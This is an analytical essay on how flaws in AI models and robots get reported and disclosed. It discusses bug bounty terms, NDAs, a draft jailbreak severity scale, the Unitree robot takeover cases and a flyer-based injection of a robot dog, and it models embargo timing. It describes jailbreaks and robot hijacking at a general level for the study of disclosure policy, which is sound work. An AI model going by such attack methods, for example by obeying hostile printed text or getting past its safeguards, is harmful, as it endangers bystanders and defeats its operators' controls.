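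According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as the extraction of training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes them. It pays $250 to $20,000 for security flaws and directs people with jailbreaks to a safety email address.

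| Channel for jailbreaks | Who can use it | Payment | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted or invited applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic, other subjects | Anyone, by email | None promised | Unclear | Unclear |
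| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No, under the NDA | Unclear |
| Google | Anyone, through the product | None | No NDA mentioned | No NDA mentioned |
| Meta | The bounty excludes jailbreaks | None | No NDA mentioned | No NDA mentioned |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None | No NDA mentioned | No NDA mentioned |

Someone who jailbreaks a robot therefore has more freedom to publish than someone who finds a biological jailbreak, but gets no reward and often no promise of an answer. Third parties offer some money. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its internal parameters. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan announced a contest with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

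### The companies' reasons

A universal jailbreak for weapons knowledge would help anyone who copied it until the company blocked it, and any information the model had already revealed would remain dangerous. The critics acknowledge this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose posting such jailbreaks on social media and cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives.

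Companies can also repair a model without involving its users. Anthropic, for example, screens conversations with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It can retrain a classifier on a reported jailbreak and install the new version on its own servers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty for attacks on classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly, so that it could fix them before release. Users of a chatbot have no patch to install, so they don't need an advisory. But publication would still put pressure on the company, and outsiders may be unable to see whether it has made a repair.

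Google says a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It believes fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI has similarly excluded disallowed content from its safety programme as too complex for traditional security fixes.

Google's objection to paying is reasonable. A bounty pays for each distinct flaw, but flaws are hard to count when many different wordings can make a model fail. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. At OpenAI's price, a hundred of these would cost $5 million, and many might be variants of the same weakness. Even without paying, Google could accept detailed reports, acknowledge them and tell the finder what happened.

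The companies' reasons also conflict. If retraining usually fixes a jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe, Google has less reason to treat jailbreaks as a long-term problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to keep a fixed one secret. Secrecy protects people for longer if retraining only makes the attack less likely to succeed, but then the company can't really call the flaw resolved.

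### Permanent silence

Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. One of their main objections is to NDAs that never expire. Unlike an ordinary embargo, such an NDA may silence the finder permanently, so governments and the public can't learn how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

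A company could reply that a jailbreak it has fixed may still work on a competitor's model. That is a good reason to keep the prompt unpublished and to warn the competitor, but the NDAs don't clearly let the finder give that warning.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under the NDA. Finders could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a deadline had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies. The public would then get the first two of the five levels of detail and perhaps some of the third. This addresses the worry about weapons knowledge fairly well, as long as the description is too vague for readers to rebuild the jailbreak.

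In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, as the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported. A bounty participant could similarly disclose that a biological jailbreak exists, what it is for and how quickly it was found without helping an attacker much, particularly after a fix.

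### Grading, unanswered reports and legal risk

The company that receives a jailbreak report also decides how serious the jailbreak is, often by criteria that it doesn't publish. It has a reason to understate the severity, because companies like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, yet finds that they dispute how serious its reports are, set their own repair schedules and don't guarantee that they will act.

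OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports when *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems may be robust. Without a public record of accepted and rejected reports, outsiders can't tell whether that explains the low figures or whether OpenAI is grading too harshly.

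Some finders never receive a grade for their report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted screenshots as evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. On its website, in xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises to "take every report seriously". This one case doesn't show how the company treats other reports, but a finder who receives only an automated reply can't tell whether anyone has read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting buttons, but they received no acknowledgement and had nowhere to describe a method.

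The researchers suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since recording a danger creates evidence that the company knew about it. This is plausible, but the researchers have no direct evidence that it explains what happened at SpaceXAI, and having too few staff to handle reports would produce the same result.

People who find jailbreaks also take a legal risk, because testing one means making a model produce content that the company's usage rules forbid. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and that these bans could be read broadly enough to cover safety research. Companies often promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith (a "safe harbour"), but this promise may not protect people who report jailbreaks if the company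 excludes jailbreaks from its security programme.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for a central coordinator and a safe harbour covering a much broader range of flaws. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers now tell nobody about the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They also recommend a standard report form that states how often a prompt produces the bad result. For a robot, such a report would be more useful than a rule that ignores attacks that succeed less than 50% of the time.

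Much of the critics' case is based on the experience of people who look for jailbreaks and would benefit from better pay and credit. Their complaints about NDAs and exclusions are easier to verify, because the companies' published terms largely support them.

Some outside testers have begun setting their own disclosure terms. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in August 2026, treats universal jailbreaks as security flaws when a specific fix is feasible. Transluce tells the developer first, generally publishes within 60 days, and may warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. It may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon. It may also give no advance notice to a company that offers no safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action for people who find flaws. When Transluce tests under a binding NDA, the company's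 terms still apply.

### Why cyber jailbreaks get better terms

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks drops most of the restrictions the critics dislike. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company opened it because of outside pressure, after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. They want the same terms for biological and other jailbreaks.

Keeping a jailbreak secret may also do little good if other models can already do what it unlocks. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found under the reported jailbreak. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product,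 but if these results are right, keeping that jailbreak secret would have denied attackers very little. Secrecy would deny them more if a jailbreak unlocked something only one model could do.

Even in this channel, the finder has to agree on a publication date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline after which the finder may publish without that agreement, so the channel may put little pressure on Anthropic to fix flaws quickly. Anthropic does set target timelines for flaws it reports to other software makers.

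### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In 2026 Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, developed with partners in its Glasswing security project. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

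| Axis | What it measures | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools already do the same | The model works at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The attacker needs skill with language models and does much of the work | The model does most of the work |
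| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise that level, for instance if no fix is possible soon, but can't lower it. This limits one kind of self-serving grading, but a company can still score the individual axes too low.

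Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have been rated severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. SecurityBrief UK explains that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it offers more than is already widely available. A rating can therefore go out of date even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same.

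A jailbreak gets zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and full marks once it is public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since a public jailbreak needs a faster response. But it also lets a finder raise a flaw's severity rating by publishing it, or lower the rating by signing an NDA. A company could then cite the lower rating as a reason not to hurry.

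One person's silence is also weak evidence of how hard a jailbreak is for others to find. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). If the first finder had kept such a jailbreak confidential, it could have scored zero for discoverability even though another expert might have found it in a day. Scoring how many people know the technique separately from how hard it is to find would avoid this problem.

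### What a scale for physical harm would have to add

Anthropic's draft covers some physical danger. The company prohibits using Fable 5 to digitally sabotage power, water, transport or medical devices, so a jailbreak that helped someone hack a power plant would get a CJS rating. But the scale measures how much capability the model adds for the attacker. Someone who talks a delivery robot into ramming a pedestrian may gain no expertise, and could have pushed the pedestrian by hand. On a strict reading, the capability gain is zero and the attack would be rated informational.

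A scale for robots would need to measure the injury they can cause. The additions suggested here are analysis and don't come from Anthropic or its partners.

The machine's force is the most obvious one. A 15-kilogram robot dog moving at 3 metres per second has about 68 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 15 × 3²). A 1,500-kilogram car at 14 metres per second, roughly 50 kilometres per hour, has 147,000 joules, more than 2,000 times as much. Energy is only a rough guide to danger, since a slow industrial arm can crush someone against a wall and a light robot can carry a blade.

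The time available to stop the machine also matters. If someone needs two seconds to trigger an emergency stop, the robot dog covers 6 metres before it begins to slow down, and the car covers 28. An assessor should count only safeguards that the AI can't switch off, which would rule out the Go2's obstacle avoidance.

Bystanders' exposure also matters. A robot arm in a locked cage may be powerful and hard to stop, but it can't hurt anyone until somebody goes in. Adding up the scores, as Anthropic does, would still give the arm a high rating. It would be better to treat exposure the way the draft treats capability gain, so that a score of zero ends the assessment. A home robot that spends its day around small children would score high on exposure even if it were fairly weak.

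The breadth axis could stay, but it should measure how many machines one attacker can reach at once, from the few within earshot to a whole fleet.

The model's developer can't fill in most of these scores alone. The robot maker knows the machine's weight and how its brakes work, and the operator knows who will be standing nearby. The same prompt might be rated low on a vacuum cleaner and critical on a lorry, so a developer that received the report would have to ask its customers what they had built before judging how urgent the fix was.

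## Whether the maker of a robot can and will fix the flaw

A private report achieves little if the company can't repair the flaw or doesn't try. The case for publishing also depends on repairs, as Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on when published research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have learned the method anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if somebody can find an effective fix and distribute it cheaply.

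Ordinary software often meets both of the defenders' conditions, because one company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers at little cost. Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI researchers took their ideas about openness from software security without showing that fixes in AI are as good or as cheap. Their paper is about research in general, but the same questions apply to a single flaw in a robot.

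The time owners take to install a fix can matter as much as the time the maker takes to write it. Suppose, for illustration, that each day 2% of the owners who haven't yet updated their robots do so. About 55% of the robots (0.98^30) would still have the flaw after 30 days, the time Project Zero allows for installation, and 16% would still have it after 90 days. A repair to the maker's cloud service would protect all of them on the first day. This gap between updating robots and repairing a cloud service appears in one company's record.

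Unitree makes the G1 humanoid and the Go2 robot dog. Within about a year, it received two sets of reports on ways to take over its robots by Bluetooth, and it handled them very differently.

### UniPwn

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, working with Konstantin Severov, found the Bluetooth flaws that they later published as UniPwn. The flaws affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. These robots all accepted the same built-in encryption key, and an attacker could run commands through the software that connected them to Wi-Fi. The affected models share firmware that descends from a single codebase, according to *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, so the same mistake spread to all of them.

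AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a hackers' group, gives the main dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | The finders contact Unitree by email and through one of its public code pages |
| 20 July | Unitree indicates that a fix may take years |
| 20 September | The finders publish |
| 26 September | Four CVE identifiers for the flaws are public |
| 7 October | A check confirms that recent updates don't fix the flaw AHA! describes |

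Unitree had 129 days between first contact and publication, more than Project Zero's 90. It stopped replying in July, according to IEEE RAS, and in the same month Makris posted the encryption keys on X. Makris had already had bad experiences with the company over the earlier discovery of a backdoor in the older Go1 robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) explains that anyone who came across a public web interface could see where Go1 robots were and, without logging in, watch live video from those online.

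Part of the repair may have been slow because replacing a key that every robot shares means changing the phone app as well as the robots, and an owner who updates only one of them may no longer be able to connect. But the unsafe handling of Wi-Fi settings was an ordinary programming mistake, and it is hard to see why correcting it should take years. AHA! treats the two problems as separate. Securing the login would block this attack, but anyone who logged in could still gain complete control of the robot.

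Given Unitree's estimate, there was little to gain from waiting longer. Releasing so much detail is harder to defend. The finders' proof of concept only restarted the robot, but a skilled reader could use the accompanying material to build a full takeover. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics and wasn't involved in publishing UniPwn, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Owners could follow that advice without the exploit. However, the keys had been public for two months, and Unitree might have ignored a vaguer warning as it had ignored the finders' messages.

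Nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. This was a big change from "years", and it fits the finding by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues that makers release patches faster once a flaw is public. But AHA! checked eight days after the announcement and found the flaw still in place.

It isn't clear when the last affected robots became safe. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported in May on tests by Benn Jordan, who makes technology videos. One of Jordan's pictures shows a Unitree robot dog running commands he had entered in place of a Wi-Fi password, which looks very much like UniPwn. If his robot had old firmware, Unitree may have written a fix that hadn't reached it.

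### The police force that did not answer

The finders also tried to warn Nottinghamshire police in England, who had begun testing a Go2, but the police ignored them. Makris told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, whose article IEEE RAS carries, that he and Finisterre would have disclosed the flaw to the force before publishing.

This was a missed chance to reduce the danger without waiting for Unitree. The force could have turned off Bluetooth or kept the robot in storage, and it needed only the first two levels of detail to decide. AHA! points out that people reportedly use Unitree robots in hostage situations and to deal with bombs. An attacker who took over a robot there would endanger officers and the public, and the robot could infect other robots within range.

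The account comes from the finders and doesn't establish why nobody replied. An unexpected message from a stranger about hacking a police robot could easily look like a fraud or a sales pitch. A police force can also be harder to reach than a software company, since it may have no public address for reporting flaws in equipment bought from someone else. One unanswered message is therefore weak evidence that operators don't care about such warnings, but it does mean a finder can't count on an operator to act when the maker has failed to.

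### A faster reply

On 29 October 2025, less than six weeks after UniPwn came out, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme asked Unitree how to report a flaw in the Go2. He and a colleague, Ruikai, had bought a Go2 and spent a week looking for ways to hack it. Unitree replied the next day and asked them to repeat the attack on a newer version of the firmware. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes what followed.

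The first attack no longer worked on the newer version they tested, so the two researchers looked for another and found one that day. Unitree reproduced both attacks by 18 November and opened an official security centre the day after. At the end of December the researchers gave notice that 60 days had passed. They published in late February 2026, about four months after first contact and a few days after Unitree sent out an update.

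Laflamme praises Unitree's staff as prompt and professional, though he thinks the company needs more of them. Unitree was less successful at keeping his report secret. He had put the technical details at a private web address that he gave only to Unitree, and in early November a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the link on X. Laflamme believes the researcher made an honest mistake but should never have had the link. Nobody has publicly explained how the researcher got it.

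One of the two flaws will probably remain in the EDU versions of the robot, which Unitree sells to laboratories and developers. Laflamme attributes this to "the nature and requirements of that offering" and says it could change. Buyers of these versions want to write their own programs and send commands directly to the machine, so access that looks like a flaw in a household robot may be a feature they paid for. Unitree may therefore have good reason to leave the flaw in place even if it can fix it. A deadline is then unlikely to lead to a patch, and buyers mostly need a clear warning about where they can use the robot safely.

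### The G1 in 2026

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and found a way to take it over from Bluetooth range without pairing. Each robot now had a secret key that only Unitree's cloud service could unlock, but the service would unlock it for anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach further flaws in the robot's software. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a hijacked G1 could attack others nearby, although Laflamme tried this on only two robots in one room.

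Laflamme warned that an attacker could turn off a G1's collision detection and run the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), into a child.

Unitree fixed the cloud service first. Laflamme had found that flaw in May, and by early August, about two months after his report, the company had added the missing ownership check. On 6 August it paid him $5,000: $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for a separate flaw in the robot's chatbot software. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his total at $6,700, which may include a later payment. Laflamme called working with Unitree close to ideal.

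The faults inside the robot took longer to fix. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, an advisory from a company that catalogues flaws, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Laflamme published his findings as UniBLEed on 27 August. A day later, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that no fixed firmware version had been verified. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that this version should block the attack, but Laflamme hadn't checked it himself.

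The full details were therefore public for five days before the firmware came out, and for longer before owners everywhere could install it. But the repair to the cloud service had already blocked the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. According to The Hacker News, a stranger would now need an account linked to that particular robot, or a key obtained earlier. The remaining risk came mainly from insiders and anyone who had collected keys before the repair. Laflamme could have removed some of that risk by waiting another week or two, and it isn't obvious what owners gained from having the technical details before the firmware.

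A company can fix a reported attack and still leave most of the underlying weakness in place, as UniBLEed suggests Unitree did after UniPwn. On the G1, Unitree had replaced the shared key with a separate key for each robot, which made the login much stronger. But the Wi-Fi software behind the login still mishandled what users entered as a password, much as AHA! had warned. Once the cloud service gave the keys away, an attacker could get past the login and reach that flaw.

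### What changed, and what two cases can show

The obvious explanation for the better response is that UniPwn embarrassed Unitree. The technology press covered it, and AHA! records that Congress noticed. If this was the cause, the main benefit of publishing UniPwn went to people who owned Unitree robots a year later, while those who owned them in September 2025 bore the risk. Shevlane and Dafoe ask about one publication and one fix, so their questions would not capture that benefit, which comes from how the maker handles the next report.

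Other explanations fit about as well. Unitree was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai at a valuation of around $7 billion, according to Laflamme, and had begun selling humanoids through Amazon, so it had more to lose from a second scandal. Unlike Makris and Finisterre, Laflamme also started without a bad history with Unitree, and the first fix he needed from the company in 2026 was to its cloud service, which is the easiest kind to deliver.

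The security centre is a weaker explanation than it seems, because Unitree answered Laflamme within a day in October, three weeks before the centre opened. A monitored contact address seems to have mattered more than the formal programme, although the bounty may have encouraged Laflamme to go on to examine the G1.

Unitree had also not become good at finding its own mistakes. In December 2025, a month after the centre opened, Qu, Xu and Xiao gave their talk on its robots at the Chaos Communication Congress. The organiser, the Chaos Computer Club, says they found a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Five months later, Laflamme found that the cloud service would unlock other people's robots. The two errors may have been unrelated, but both concerned who is allowed to control which robot, and a thorough review after the first might have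 caught the second.

The firmware updates that deliver repairs were also vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes a weakness in the encryption that protects these updates for the Go2 and other Unitree models. An attacker could obtain what is needed to decrypt an update, alter it, and have a robot trust the result. Updating is still good advice, but owners need to be sure that the update comes from Unitree.

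Two cases can't separate these causes, and nobody can know how Unitree would have responded without UniPwn. But the cases do show that finders are wrong when they assume a company's past behaviour settles how it will treat the next report. Someone who had read only about UniPwn in October 2025 might reasonably have skipped private reporting and published at once. Laflamme wrote to the company anyway, and his reports led to an update for the Go2 and a repair to the cloud service before he published.

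### Other makers

The table below adds three cases to the Unitree reports. It is a sample of recent public reports about taking over or misleading robots, not a survey.

| Report | Was the maker told first? | How the maker responded | What the finders made public | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias Robotics on the Unitree G1, September 2025 | Its founder says Unitree ignored repeated contact | No useful reply, by his account | A technical paper | Unclear |
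| UniPwn, September 2025 | Yes, 129 days before | Replied, then went silent | Full details and a proof of concept | Missing on 7 October 2025 |
| Laflamme and Ruikai on the Unitree Go2, February 2026 | Yes, about four months before | Replied within a day | A detailed account of both attacks | One flaw fixed, the other likely to stay in EDU versions |
| VicOne's flyer attack on a robot dog, 2026 | The dog ran a model trained for the purpose | Does not apply | A live demonstration | No simple fix |
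| Shark robot vacuums, 2026 | Apparently | Repaired its cloud service | The type of flaw and its scale | Fixed in July 2026 |
| Laflamme on the Unitree G1, August 2026 | Yes, about three months before | Repaired its cloud service and paid a bounty | A detailed account of the attack | Cloud fixed; new firmware said to block the attack |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, 2026 | Unclear | No solution reported | An official advisory | None reported |

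The Alias paper, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), is unusual because the researchers also ran an AI agent on the G1 and had it prepare an attack on the manufacturer's cloud service. A maker that doesn't answer a report like this leaves both its customers and its own systems at risk.

The two fastest confirmed repairs in the table were to cloud services, where one repair can protect many robots. In the Shark case, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 watched one region of the service for 24 hours and saw about 674,000 vacuums respond in a way linked to the vulnerable command feature. He had taken over only his own vacuum. If each owner had needed to install the repair, many of those vacuums would probably still be open to attack.

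One flaw in Ghost Robotics' robot let anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi open its control page without logging in, then watch its cameras and steer it. Another let an attacker cut off the real operator and prevent them from taking back control. Adding a login to a control page is well understood, so a solution probably exists even though none has been reported. Ghost Robotics may be testing a fix, or may have told its military customers privately. Outsiders can't tell whether a maker is working quietly or doing nothing, which is a good reason for makers to publish at least a date.

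The table's sample is skewed. Four of its seven rows concern Unitree, partly because, as Mayoral-Vilches explains, its robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy. A maker whose machines cost ten times as much may look safer only because fewer outsiders have examined them. The table also leaves out reports still under embargo, finders who signed non-disclosure agreements, and the many academic attacks on models running in a simulator, where there is often no product to repair and no obvious company to warn.

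### When nobody owns the weakness

Unitree was clearly responsible for fixing all the flaws in its robots, even when a repair was slow. A weakness in a shared AI model is different, because several organisations may have contributed to the behaviour and perhaps none of them can correct it everywhere.

The flyer attack in the table shows how this can happen. VicOne, a company that sells security for vehicles and robots, demonstrated it at a conference in Taiwan. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, the robot dog ran a vision-language-action model trained to take a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer and make a heart shape at a picture of a smiling woman. A researcher put a conference flyer with large words about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog raised its fists. VicOne has a commercial interest in such demonstrations, and a robot already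 trained to fight is an easy target. But the attack didn't depend on a bug in the dog's firmware, so the manufacturer would have had no faulty code to correct.

A developer can update a hosted model for every customer at once. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer can release an improved version but can't change the copies people already have.

Those copies are often built from several models and trained by several groups. OpenVLA, which researchers from Stanford and elsewhere released in 2024, combines a language model from Meta with image-processing models from Meta and Google. The researchers trained the combination on recordings of robots at work, and other people can train it further for their own machines. If a finder discovers that printed words mislead a warehouse robot built this way, the cause could lie in the original language model, in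 the way the parts were joined, or in the last round of training. A corrected language model from Meta wouldn't help the warehouse until somebody had rebuilt the robot's model on top of it, retrained it on the robot's tasks, and checked that it still worked safely.

A chain like this can fail even if everyone in it is fairly reliable. If the model's developer, the robot maker and the robot's owner each have an independent 70% chance of doing their part within 90 days, the chance that all three finish in time is 0.7^3, or about 34%. In practice the chances aren't independent, and the first delay is likely to cause others, since a robot maker can't test an improved model until the developer has built it.

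The robot maker can add its own checks outside the model, such as a separate program that reviews each planned movement or a speed limit that the model can't change. It can also switch models. In the tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, the printed notes worked far less often on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B than on GPT-4o. This doesn't show that Qwen is safer overall, since a model might ignore hostile notes because it reads poorly, and it would then ignore warning signs too. All three models in the tests followed some of the notes, so no single model developer could have fixed the weakness across the field.

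BT6's attack on the Go2 through its camera and microphone, which Antipov reported, divides responsibility differently, between Unitree, which built the robot dog, and Google, which built the models that controlled it. Google could train its models to follow voices and signs less readily, but it can't know what every robot should obey. Unitree could limit what the dog will do near a person, whatever command the model sends. This seems the more dependable protection, because it would also work after the next jailbreak. But it would remove some of the flexibility that Unitree's customers like, and the company could fairly reply that the mistake was in Google's model.

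The finder of a weakness has to decide what would count as a repair before setting a deadline for one. If the weakness is in an open-weight model, some affected robots may never be fixed, so an embargo that lasts until all of them are fixed may never end. It makes more sense to give robot makers a fixed period to add checks outside the model, then publish the type of weakness and how often attacks using it succeed. Holding back the exact inputs for longer could still protect people whose robots run old copies of the model, but no one has a list of those robots, so the finder won't know when the last one has gone out of use.

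## What withholding achieves when attacks can be found automatically

How much an embargo protects people depends on how long the repair takes and how soon an attacker finds the same flaw.

### The days that secrecy buys

Suppose the maker needs F days to deliver a fix. If the finder publishes a working method at once, users are at risk for all F days. Under an embargo they are at risk only from the day an attacker finds the method independently, and not at all if the fix comes first. Assume that hostile rediscovery happens at random, at a constant rate of r per day. The chance that an attacker has the method by day t is then 1 − e^(−rt), the same expression that gave the odds for the train brakes. Adding up that chance over every day from 0 to F gives the expected exposure:

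F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r days

The term after the minus sign is the number of days that secrecy gains. It cannot exceed 1/r, the average time an attacker needs to find the flaw, however long the embargo lasts.

| Assumed rate of hostile rediscovery | Exposure if the fix takes 90 days | Exposure if the fix takes 730 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% within a year | 0.65 days | 41 days |
| One third within 90 days | 16 days | 516 days |
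| One day on average | 89 days | 729 days |
| Method published at once | 90 days | 730 days |

These rates are illustrative. The lowest comes from a 2017 study of secret exploits. The middle one is based on Bagnall's estimate that people report about a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. It also depends on the assumption, which Bagnall did not make, that every repeat comes from an attacker within 90 days. The highest represents a jailbreak that a search program can replace in a day.

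At the lowest rate, a 90-day embargo removes more than 99% of the exposure. At the middle rate, it removes 74 of the 90 days of exposure, but a two-year embargo removes only 214 of 730. At the highest rate, either embargo removes one day.

### What the calculation leaves out

Publication may speed up the fix, as it seems to have done at Unitree. In the two-year case at the middle rate, publishing at once would reduce exposure if it led the maker to finish the fix in under 516 days. In the 90-day case, the maker would have to finish in under 16 days, which few makers of physical machines could manage.

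Publication also adds attackers, because it makes the method available to everyone, whereas someone who rediscovers a flaw may keep it to himself. If a day of public knowledge does three times the harm of a day on which one attacker knows, publication would have to shorten the time to a fix from two years to 172 days to do no more harm than withholding.

People who rediscover a flaw may also be friendly, since almost all the available counts come from people who reported what they found. If only a tenth of the rediscoveries at the middle rate were hostile, exposure during a 90-day embargo would fall from 16 days to less than two. But an attacker may already know about the flaw when the embargo begins, in which case secrecy gives no protection.

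The most misleading assumption is probably that attackers find flaws at a constant rate. Suppose they find a third of all flaws on the first day and never find the rest. Over 90 days, secrecy would protect the easy third for one day and the others for the whole period. Average exposure would be about 30 days, but no single flaw would be exposed for close to that long. A finder can therefore learn more from how hard a particular flaw was to find than from any general rate.

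### How often people find the same flaw

The lowest rate in the table comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report that used data on more than 200 exploits a private group had held between 2002 and 2016. Others had found and disclosed less than 1% of the underlying flaws after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

This data set supports more than one estimate. Ablon and Bogart also put the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years, which at a constant rate would mean that about 13% come to light each year. Exposure during a 90-day embargo would then be 1.6 days, which is still very little. A more serious problem is that they counted flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this is not quite what worried critics. An enemy who found one of the flaws and kept quiet would not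 appear in the figures.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Android, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of the flaws, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because the first version included some reports that Google's own testing software had generated automatically. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, but its records omit even the second discovery of Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014.

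More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In Android, 13.9% of the flaws had a second finder by then. The share had risen to only 21.6% after six months, whereas at a constant pace it would have reached 36% after 90 days, slightly above the middle rate in the table. This looks much more like a mixture of easy and hard flaws than like a constant rate. It also shows that rediscovery could be quick before anyone used language models to find flaws. The true rates were probably higher, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out.

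#### Tests with AI

Several groups have since tested whether AI models find the same flaws as one another. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. The models were given the affected files but not told what was wrong with them. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts, and the ten together found 85. Three inexpensive models, with four attempts each, found 70 for $66 in total.

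AISLE ran this study on flaws it had discovered itself, and an attacker would not usually know which files to read. Six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos were harder to find. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, even though each model received the right file. Newer models would presumably do better.

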